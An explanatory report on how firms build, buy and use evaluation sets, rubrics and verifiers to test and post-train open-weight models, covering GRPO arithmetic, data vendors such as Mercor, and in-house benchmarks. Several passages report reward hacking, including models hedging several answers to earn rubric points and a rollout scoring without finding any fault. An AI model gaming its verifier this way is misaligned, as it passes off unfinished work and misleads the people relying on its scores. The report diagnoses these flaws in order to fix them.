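# Evaluation sets and verifiers for post-training open-weight models in firms: who builds them and what they cost

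## What evaluation sets and verifiers are, and how they train an open-weight model

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of tasks that a firm or developer uses to measure how well an AI model does some kind of work. A verifier, which many authors call a grader, scores the model's attempt at a task. It can be a computer program, a comparison with a known answer, or a list of criteria that a judge applies. Both were first used for testing and are now also used for training, because scores that separate good attempts from bad ones can be used to make the model produce more of the good ones.

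This training is part of post-training, which changes the behaviour of a model that has already learned language from a very large body of text. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) names three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from people's choices between answers; and reinforcement learning, in which a verifier scores the model's attempts.

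An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and train further. Much of what is called open-source AI is open only in this narrower sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires. According to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the largest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026.

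### A contract-review task

Suppose a company's legal department wants a model to review suppliers' contracts. One task could ask it to compare an attached supply agreement with the company's contracting policy and write a memo of at most two pages on the clauses the company should refuse. The model also gets the agreement, the policy, and tools for searching and writing documents, which together make up the environment. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the first reading to the finished memo.

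The verifier here is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to this one task must meet. A lawyer read the agreement, found three faults in it, and gave each criterion a weight. The table shows the rubric and the results of four rollouts.

| Criterion | Weight | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the supplier's liability stops at three months' fees (policy: at least twelve) | 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
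| Reports that the contract renews itself unless the company gives 90 days' notice | 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Reports that the data-protection schedule is missing from the file | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Raises no objection to the termination clause, which complies with the policy | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps to two pages | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Score** | **10** | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

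A second language model, called an LLM judge, reads each memo and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and phrases common errors in the positive, as the fourth criterion does, so that avoiding the error earns the points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives errors a negative weight and credits the model when it avoids them, which is arithmetically equivalent.

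Real tasks have this shape but are much larger. The legal software company Harvey published a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to hand in. Experts wrote over 75,000 criteria for the benchmark, or about sixty per task. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, which are close to the invented case.

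With a few hundred such tasks, the department has an evaluation set. If it also wants to train a model on them, it must set some aside as a held-out set that is not used in training. Otherwise, a rising score could mean only that the model has learned the quirks of those contracts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run that used 402 tasks and held out a fifth of them.

Together, the four rollouts met 9 of 20 criteria, a criterion pass rate of 45%. None met all five of its criteria, so the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which an attempt meets every criterion, is zero. A lawyer who must sign the memo will probably care more about the all-pass rate.

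These numbers mean little if the task is vague. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good task as one where two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. It also recommends keeping a reference solution that passes every check, as proof that the task is solvable and the verifier works. If the company's policy had asked only for a "reasonable" limit on liability, two lawyers could have disagreed about rollout 1, and its score would have been partly noise.

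### Program, reference answer or rubric

The last criterion in the table needs no judge, since a program can count pages. Programs suit work whose result is a number or a condition they can check, such as a tax computation that must agree with the ledger, a balance sheet that must balance, or a filing that must exist in the system after the model reports making it. They are quick and cheap, and they give the same result every time. However, Anthropic notes that they can fail a valid answer because the programmer did not expect its form.

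A reference answer suits questions whose answers are already known, such as the expiry date of a lease or a company's revenue in a given quarter. A verifier can check that a model's answer matches the reference exactly, or a language model can judge whether the two mean the same thing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* combines both methods in its worked example. A model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", and adds an explanation. Half the score depends on an exact match on the verdict, and the other half comes from a second model that compares the explanation with a sample one.

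For longer tasks, the reference is one of several good answers and may not be the best. Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced attorneys review its own legal product on 50 complex tasks, and they judged its response stronger than the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of them. The company benefits from publishing this result, but even if the true share were half as large, a verifier that rewarded closeness to the reference would penalize better work on about one task in five.

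Rubrics suit memos, advice and negotiated drafts, which make up much of professional work and can be worded in many ways but must get several separate things right. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a check against one known answer is itself a rubric with a single criterion. Grading with a rubric also requires a judge, whose verdicts can vary from one reading to the next and need regular comparison with those of human experts. But the rubric makes the judge's job easier. When Gunjal and colleagues showed language models pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered, models of every size picked the approved answer more often when given a rubric, and the smallest models improved most.

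### One task, three uses

In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry, Barber and Denain describe three uses of the same task. The simplest is to measure a model, which attempts every task in the set, preferably several times because its output varies between runs. Anthropic calculates that a model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, and a legal department may well want to know the lower figure.

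The task can also supply examples for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate a good answer. The example can be a lawyer's own memo or a rollout that scored high, and one good example per task is enough.

The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which needs several rollouts of differing quality on each task. This is the main use among the AI laboratories that buy most of the tasks. An employee of a company that builds tasks told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

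Training a model to imitate expert answers is simpler than reinforcement learning from rubrics, but it scored lower in a comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning from physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The gap is wide, though the comparison somewhat favours the second model because the final test used the same kind of rubrics as its training.

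*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of training a small model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One used only solutions from the model as it was before this training, while the other used new solutions generated as the model changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the second later did clearly better. This is a reason to value a reusable verifier above a set of marked examples, because a verifier can score attempts the model makes after the experts have finished their work.

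### From four scores to a change in the model

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the method on which much of this training now rests, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of rollouts on one task, the verifier scores them, and each score becomes an advantage, which states how far that rollout stands above or below its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

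The mean for the four memos is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.4, and the distances from the mean are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The squared distances average 0.02, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives this version of the formula, which divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

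The training program then adjusts the weights so that the text of rollout 4 becomes more likely and the text of rollout 1 less likely. Every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best memo becomes more likely along with the finding about liability. The program keeps the change small by limiting how far a single update can shift any probability and by penalizing drift from the starting model. The model then makes new rollouts on other tasks, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and *Autorubric* used eight.

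In the example, rollout 2 found the most serious fault in the contract and rollout 3 missed it, yet both scored 0.4 and neither affects the update. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a flaw of adding up points, since different patterns of success can earn the same reward. The weights also determine what the model learns. If the lawyer had given the liability criterion a weight of 6 instead of 4, rollout 2 would have scored 0.5 and rollout 3 only 0.33, and the model would have moved towards rollout 2 and away from rollout 3.

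Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. So when a group's attempts are nearly equal, a small mistake by the judge can determine the direction of the update.

No rollout noticed the missing schedule, so that criterion lowered all four scores by the same amount. The differences between the scores didn't change, and the model learned nothing about missing schedules. Likewise, if every rollout passes every criterion, or every rollout fails every criterion, each score equals the mean and each advantage is zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses, the group then adds nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

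Strict scoring makes this more likely. If the department had rewarded only memos that met all five criteria, all four rollouts would have scored zero and the effort of producing them would have been wasted. Partial credit avoids that, but it also rewards incomplete work. According to ZenML's summary, *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks*, Harvey's own training combines the two approaches. The reward depends on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect rollout.

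Where scoring is pass or fail, the usual remedy is to discard the uninformative groups and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that its model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 with this method. The extra sampling takes more computing time. By a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that passes a task with probability p needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a pass and a failure. That is 3 attempts when p is one half, about 10 when p is 10%, and 100 when p is 1%. Even a realistic, well-written task can therefore be nearly useless for training a model that almost always passes or almost always fails it.

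Rollout 1 shows a different weakness, because it found no fault in the contract and still earned 0.2 for being short and raising no false alarm. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the work. The small run in *Autorubric* shows a mild sign of the same problem. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts.

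### Why the weights matter

This arithmetic does not require an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model can offer the same training as a service, as OpenAI did, but the customer never holds the trained model and so depends on the seller's timetable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access to its fine-tuning service in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new training after 6 January 2027. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, the only model on which it had offered reinforcement learning. Other sellers may continue for a time, and Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own service for o4-mini in April.

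A firm that trains an open-weight model keeps the result. It can train on rented machines and then export the weights. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, part of the manual for one such training service, explains how. The firm can also run the model on computers it controls, which Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes as part of the appeal for companies with confidential data. Open models are now only modestly less capable than closed ones, and Mozilla puts them about four months behind. Even so, Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) found in August 2026 that open-weight models were far from the norm in business and that many companies were still experimenting with them.

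An evaluation set stays useful longer than trained weights, which a better base model may make outdated within months. A firm can use the same contract tasks to test next year's model on the day it is released, and to train it if training still seems worthwhile.

### When something lighter is enough

Reinforcement learning is the heaviest method available, and even the companies that sell it advise trying others first. In Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, Lin Qiao, chief executive of the training company Fireworks, recommends different methods for different problems. If the model lacks facts, retrieval can find relevant documents and give them to the model. If its answers have the wrong form, supervised examples can correct them. Preference tuning is for matters of taste, and reinforcement learning is for a model that is weak at the specialised task itself.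 If a model does well but is too slow or expensive, she recommends distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A companion guide, Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence*, advises using the lightest method that improves the score on the evaluation set.

In the contract example, a model that has never seen the company's policy should be given the file, because training is not a sensible substitute. If it writes its memos as essays when the department wants a table of clauses, a clearer instruction may be enough, or if that fails, a few dozen example memos. But if it has the policy and uses the right layout, and still overlooks the missing schedule in most long agreements, the weakness is in how it reviews contracts. Reinforcement learning can then build on the agreements where it does notice the missing schedule.

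Two staff members of Prime Intellect, another company that sells training, are stricter. They put training last, after reading the records of failed attempts, repairing the evaluation set and improving retrieval, according to hamel.dev's summary of their session, *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*. Repairing the evaluation set can matter a great deal. On one public benchmark of computer tasks, they raised a model's score from 46.3% to about 61% just by allowing five times as long for each task. A firm that had skipped this check might have paid for training to fix a problem caused by its time limit.

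They would train only if a program or judge can verify a correct answer automatically and the model already scores above 0 and below 100. OpenAI sets much the same conditions and adds that qualified experts should agree on the answer. The advice deserves some weight because it comes from sellers and discourages some potential customers from buying. It also means a firm needs the evaluation set before it can know whether it needs the training.

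### Who should build the set

Someone has to find the contracts, decide what a good memo contains and write it down as criteria. A firm can buy this work from data vendors, which sell tasks, verifiers, environments or the time of experts who write them. A founder told Barber and Denain that vendors' main attraction is that they can staff a large project faster than a customer could hire. The argument for the firm doing the work itself is that its own people know its policy and its clients. Qiao agrees at least on quality, which she thinks a company's product team can judge best. A third option is to leave most of the writing to AI models. Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data vendor Scale AI, had OpenAI's models write the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions from the questions' existing reference answers.

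## Buying tasks and verifiers from specialist data vendors

A legal department that wants a few hundred tasks like the supplier contract above needs lawyers with time to spare, people who can turn a lawyer's judgement into criteria, software for the model to work in, and reviewers to catch mistakes. Few firms have all of these, but data vendors do because they repeat the work for many customers. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, started in 2023 and has published a benchmark, an account of how it built the benchmark, and several training runs. Most of the figures below about its methods and results come from Mercor itself, which publishes them partly to win customers.

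### The vendors' case

Mercor recruits and pays lawyers, doctors, bankers, engineers and other professionals to write tasks and criteria. Its sales page for businesses, *Your agent is only as good as your evals*, advertises a network of more than five million experts, along with 200,000 people trained to write evaluations. The hours they work are a better guide to capacity. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the transcript of a talk to companies interested in training their own models, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody says they worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. That is roughly the full-time work of 5,000 people, a small fraction of the advertised network but far more than a legal department could assemble.

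Vendors also sell supervision of the experts who do the work. The founder of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a young AI lab also raised the problem of contractors who secretly use a language model to do their writing. A firm that hires ten lawyers directly has to handle these problems itself, probably for the first time.

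Mercor promises a finished evaluation set within six weeks of the first conversation. It says it built 160 tasks for Ramp, a financial software company, in six weeks and 200 for Cognition, which makes a coding agent, in five. Both customers are technology companies, and both sets are for testing. Mercor's main training runs have used about ten times as many tasks, so a firm that wants to train a model should not expect to be ready in six weeks.

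Foody argues more broadly that vendors have economies of scale, and he cites the leading AI laboratories, which buy from vendors even though they could build everything themselves. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because a founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. The laboratories' reasons include avoiding the vendor's margin, keeping their training priorities confidential, and already having experts in some fields. Avoiding the margin matters less to a firm that needs only one set of tasks, because it would have to build a team and then find other work for it.

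### How Mercor builds a legal environment

In an example from Foody's talk, a lawyer from a large firm such as Latham & Watkins writes a scenario taken from a real project. The lawyer then outlines the data room, the collection of documents that lawyers would examine in such a matter, listing the messages, emails and files it should contain and the size of each file. AI models generate much of the content. Foody says the outline keeps the result realistic because the lawyer knows what such a collection looks like.

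*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Mercor's public benchmark, describes a more laborious procedure. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and associate, with one expert playing the client, and spent five to ten days on a project, sending emails and producing the documents from scratch. The benchmark has 33 of these simulated projects, which Mercor calls worlds. Twelve are legal projects, with an average of 161 files each. In 22 of the 33 worlds, every company is fictional.

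Mercor then loads the files into working copies of office software. A typical world has nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets. It leaves out web search so that results can be repeated. Such copies are often faulty. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that some suppliers use AI to generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. According to Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the company's own presentation tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, and its PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing these and similar problems raised one untrained model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%. A firm that trains a model in a faulty environment therefore spends part of its money on teaching the model to work around the faults.

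Next, experts write the tasks. One task in the legal environment is to compare the maximum total liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under a petroleum statute. The model has to find the relevant facts in the data room. The experts test their drafts on leading models and revise the tasks until they are hard enough.

They also write a rubric and a reference answer, then grade the answer against the rubric to check that they agree. The legal tasks have between four and five criteria on average, far fewer than the sixty or so in Harvey's benchmark, and each criterion covers something essential to the answer. Only 20 of the 160 legal tasks require the model to create or edit a file. The rest require a message, often with a definite answer, so a department that mainly drafts and negotiates contracts would need a different set.

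The last step is to check the tasks. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks solve 96 of the 480 from scratch. This revealed minor problems in a tenth of the 96 and led to corrections elsewhere in the set. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, against an estimate of 1.70, a difference that matters when a vendor justifies its price by the length of its tasks. For training sets, Foody says that Mercor also generates ten rollouts with the model the customer wants to improve, scores them, and has software and human reviewers check the scores.

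The benchmark's LLM judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, but this comparison tested only whether the judge applied the criteria as experts did, not whether the criteria were right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor found a serious flaw in July 2026. The criteria checked only whether the right answer appeared, so models were gaining points by giving several answers to a question that had only one. Mercor had experts audit the tasks three times, kept 80 for each profession, and replaced the judge with one that gives no credit for such hedging.

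### Training GLM 4.7 on the vendor's tasks

Mercor's best-known demonstration used GLM 4.7, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, trained it on Mercor's tasks. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that in an earlier run, training on 874 tasks nearly doubled the all-pass rate of the previous version, GLM 4.6, from only 3.8%.

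Foody says that training GLM 4.7 took 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing. The all-pass rate in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, or from about 8 to about 43 of the benchmark's 160 legal tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model took first place in the benchmark's corporate law ranking in February 2026. The $500,000 doesn't include the tasks, which would cost $3.6 million at the $2,000 apiece that Foody mentions for legal work.

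The vendor supplied the training tasks, wrote the test and published the result. The training and test sets use different worlds but have the same format and the same kind of rubric, so a firm's own work will resemble the training tasks less than the test did.

The scores are also harder to compare because, according to a footnote, the untrained and trained models used different agent programs, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Foody and colleagues say the untrained model's program often produces better results. If so, the comparison understates the gain. Mercor's later repairs to its tools show that software alone can move a score by several points, though probably not by twenty-two.

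The scores also predate the discovery that models could raise their scores by hedging. The trained model's final answers were about three times as long as the original model's. Foody and colleagues considered this increase moderate, and noted that the original often replied briefly that it could not find the right files. That explanation is reasonable, but a score under the corrected rules would be better evidence.

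Much of the improvement probably came from learning to work with files and tools rather than from learning law. After training, the model ran code in 98% of its rollouts, up from 19%, and finished in 43 steps on average, down from 72. Before training, it often failed to open the right documents or repeated a broken command. Better use of files and tools is useful to a law firm, but it doesn't replace training on the firm's own standards.

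It would also explain why the gains carried over to other work. Robinson (2026) tested the trained model on three more benchmarks in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*. Those results appear here with the original legal result.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | Legal tasks in a simulated project | 4.7% | 26.6% |
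| Toolathalon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations, as a share of comparisons won or tied | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| APEX | Professional tasks with the necessary files supplied | 52.5% | 58.2% |

Two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning showed no significant change. The GDPval result comes from a single run, and APEX is another of Mercor's own benchmarks. Within APEX, the gains were largest in medicine and law, while the finance score fell slightly, by less than the margin of error. The training tasks covered finance but not medicine, so professional knowledge is very unlikely to be what transferred. Robinson attributes the gains to better working habits. In one medical case, both models chose the right categories of test, but only the trained model kept the details a doctor would need.

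Mercor's follow-up in September 2026 is stronger evidence, although it too comes from the seller. Mercor trained a larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 tasks, and the all-pass rate across all three professions rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the improvement remained when the model ran in a different agent program. Mercor released the trained weights, the training script and records of the test attempts, so outsiders can examine the result, but they would have to buy the tasks to repeat the training.

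Models have improved quickly since then. Claude Fable 5.1 led Mercor's revised benchmark, published that same month, with 68.6%. The revision raised scores overall, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, a model that led in February may not be worth using by autumn. Foody says Mercor is repeating many of its runs on Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model.

### What a firm can buy

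Of the three ways of selling that Foody describes, the most common is the custom task. The customer chooses the kind of work, and the vendor writes and checks the tasks and charges per task. Some AI laboratories buy 50,000 tasks a month. For businesses, Mercor builds the set around the customer's workflows and lets the customer keep it.

The second is the ready-made dataset, which a vendor builds at its own expense and sells to several customers. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such datasets, and the 1,928 tasks in the September run are one example. Each world is a disk image containing the files and tools, and each task is a folder containing the instruction, settings and verifier. A firm can start training as soon as it has the computers running.

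A ready-made dataset contains nothing about the firm's own policies, and competitors can buy it too unless the firm pays several times more for exclusive rights. The developer of the firm's base model may also have trained on the same tasks already. The firm's training would then improve the model less, and scores on any tasks held out as a test would overstate the model's ability. Mercor already sells to developers of open-weight models, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to sell to Chinese developers as well. A buyer should ask which developers have received the dataset.

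The third is expert time, bought by the hour and directed by the customer. Harvey's dealings with Mercor began this way. Foody says Mercor now focuses less on this, but it may suit a firm that knows what it wants to test but lacks the experts, such as specialists in German payroll tax.

Mercor also sells businesses verifiers for AI agents already in use. Lei (2026), in *Agent Eval Systems*, explains that the same verifier can grade finished work, test a new version of the agent, or hold back a document until it scores high enough. The firm can also turn failures in live work into new tests. Over time, this could give it an evaluation set drawn from its own agents' mistakes, which no ready-made dataset can offer.

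### Other suppliers

Surge, Handshake and Turing, like Mercor, are older data companies that once sold mainly human-labelled examples and now also sell environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on Mercor, says that Surge concentrates on experts' preferences between answers and that Handshake recruits through its academic network. Scale AI sells training data and evaluation. Snorkel AI grew out of software that labels data using rules written by experts, which is closer to a tool for a firm's own staff than to a supply of outside lawyers.

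Environment specialists build the software in which a model practises. Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications before Mercor bought it in July 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Foody had already invested personally in Deeptune, which matters more to Mercor's shareholders than to its customers. Software makers such as Salesforce are also natural suppliers, because they know their own products' quirks.

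Most of what Barber and Denain learned about these companies concerns sales to AI laboratories, often under contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter, so it doesn't show that each of them would accept an order for 150 tasks from an insurer. Mercor has a clear offer for such customers, with a timetable and two named examples. A firm should ask the others for an example of a comparable project with a company that doesn't develop AI models. If the firm's main problem is a complicated application, it should start with the environment specialists or the application's maker. If it lacks experts, it needs a vendor with a network of them.

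### A market built for AI laboratories

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by the technology news site The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, July 2026). About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. All other customers together paid about $55 million.

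This gives a firm reason to hesitate, because it may get less attention than a laboratory that orders tens of thousands of tasks, and the vendor could run into trouble if two or three large customers cut back. According to the summary by 茄子, however, Mercor forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will together bring it more revenue than the model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor listed Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers.

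In November 2026 Mercor announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, presents the funding as a move into serving businesses, for which Mercor will build custom evaluation sets and then help train open models. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that an undisclosed part of the money went to buy employees' shares, so less than $750 million is available for this plan.

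Forecasts made to attract investors deserve some scepticism, but the plan gives Mercor a reason to treat its early business customers well. The risk to a firm is also limited if it can run the tasks, verifiers and environment without the vendor. If Mercor then changed course, the firm would lose a supplier but keep its evaluation set.

According to the same documents, as 茄子 relates, about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, and its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A firm that hired the same experts at the same rates would save roughly that third, before paying for its own recruiting, software and checking. Mercor expects the margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, when experts would receive less than half of what customers pay. Selling the same ready-made datasets repeatedly could raise the margin that far without any customer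 paying more, but a firm that orders custom work should still ask how many hours of expert time it is paying for.

### Serving laboratories and the firms wary of them

Some firms choose open-weight models partly to keep their methods from OpenAI and Anthropic, but both labs are among Mercor's largest customers. When a firm explains to Mercor how its best tax advisers review a file, it shares that method with a company that earns most of its money by training the labs' models to do the same kind of work.

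Foody's answer, which he gave to the Sequoia Capital audience, is that important customers get closed-off teams that work only for them, and that those customers own the datasets. But Mercor also presents its position between the two groups as an advantage. "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," Foody wrote in November. Both statements can be true if Mercor keeps the files separate but reuses the methods it learns. For some firms, however, the method is the valuable part. A rubric that lists what an experienced partner checks in an acquisition reveals a good deal even if it doesn't name a client.

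Mercor's *Leverage human intelligence at the scale of AI* also openly invites businesses to "contribute operational data to frontier labs" and be paid for it. This is a separate service that a firm can decline, and some will welcome the income. But it means that Mercor may offer to protect a firm's data while also wanting to buy it.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* reports a more serious allegation, made in a lawsuit, that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies might own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Even if the claim fails, the risk exists with any vendor, because an expert who works for several employers can carry material from one to another. The contract should therefore specify who owns the rubrics and the documents, whether the vendor may reuse either, and when the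 same experts may work for a competitor or a laboratory.

### The 2026 breach

In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026). Unconfirmed reports said the material might include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

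Meta paused its work with Mercor and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by July. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. Mercor still named both laboratories as customers to investors in July, and Riley cites Foody's statement that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Most large customers evidently decided that they could accept the risk or could not easily replace Mercor.

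Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and had brought in outside investigators. The attack came through a very widely used library, so a firm that built its tasks in-house might have installed the same update. But a vendor holds many customers' material in one place, which makes it a more attractive target. A breach could expose a customer's documents and its held-out set, which would be useless as a test once later models had trained on it.

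Some of this exposure is avoidable. A vendor can build tasks around fictional companies, as Mercor did for most of its benchmark, so that no client's file leaves the firm. The firm can also write the held-out tasks itself and never share them with the vendor. Lei describes a system in which the customer controls where its data is stored and how much of it the vendor sees, but concedes that a vendor with little evidence from live work is less able to find out why an agent is failing. Under the safest arrangement, the vendor therefore learns least about the firm's distinctive policies and habits, and the firm's own staff have to supply that knowledge.

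## Building tasks and verifiers inside the firm

A firm that doesn't share its most valuable material with a vendor has to make tasks from that material itself. In the contract example, the department's lawyers would choose the agreements, write the criteria and check the judge's verdicts. They know the contracting policy and which clauses have caused trouble, and they have years of marked-up drafts. If colleagues already use an AI tool for contract review, the lawyers can also see in its records where the answers fell short and how people corrected them.

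### The argument for building

In a widely reported essay of June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for building inside the firm. The Free Press Journal's *You Can Never Offload Human Learning* quotes him as saying that the real opportunity lies in "building a learning loop on top of models", not in picking the best one. In the loop that Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) describes, employees contribute their judgement, private evaluation sets measure whether the AI improves business results, and reinforcement learning environments let it practise on records of the company's real work. Nadella told Latent Space (2026) that the private evaluation sets are the most important part.

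Nadella expects the loop to compound, because each improved workflow yields better material for the next round of training. *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* quotes this passage but adds that the vision requires advances in AI design that have not yet been made. With present methods, a model learns from last month's work only if someone turns the records into tasks and trains it again, so the loop can run only as fast as the firm's people do this work.

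Microsoft also has a commercial interest in Nadella's advice. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he says he wants to build a "multi-tenant learning system", one system that many companies share. A company that followed his advice and used this product would own its tasks but rent the system from Microsoft.

### What stays confidential

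Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts more weight on secrecy. SmarterX quotes him describing training environments that are "accessible only to you" and institutional knowledge that "stays yours". Secrecy is a good reason to build tasks and verifiers in-house when a firm's method is worth more than its documents.

Building in-house reduces the number of outsiders who see a rubric, but a firm that wants no outsiders to see it has to run the judge and the training itself. An LLM judge reads the rubric along with each attempt, so if the judge is a closed model on another company's computers, that company receives both. Harvey chose Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model that a firm can run privately, as the judge for its training. Thomson Reuters used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the usual judge for its research benchmark. A hosted training service also handles the tasks.

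A firm may also lack the right to train on its records of real use. A law firm's files contain clients' secrets, and a software company's logs contain customers' work. Thomson Reuters says it does not train its model on customer data, and Harvey used none for its own, so both did without the records that are central to Nadella's argument. The legal department is better placed because the contracts it reviews are its own, although it should check what it has promised suppliers about confidentiality.

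### Thomson Reuters' evaluation sets

Thomson Reuters publishes legal, tax and news material, including the legal database Westlaw. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, which it had trained from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives an unusually full account of the work. According to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), the company had started with lighter methods, using commercial models and simple fine-tuning. These improved the tasks they targeted but damaged other abilities. A firm has to test much more than the work it wants to improve to notice that kind of damage.

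The company now has 20 in-house benchmarks, for which its experts prepared more than 11,000 items. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for building them. The first is that public questions and answers end up in other models' training data, and leading models soon score so high on them that the remaining differences mean little. The second is that public tests leave out much of what the company sells, such as drafting under a real practitioner's constraints or research across a large collection of documents.

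To add a benchmark, the team looks for an ability that no public test covers. It then finds experts in that area to write the questions, answers and rubrics from real source material. A language model screens the items for obvious mistakes before a senior reviewer checks their content. The team then picks a scoring method, freezes the set under a version number, and later retires items that have become too easy. The version number prevents the common error of a score rising because someone changed the test.

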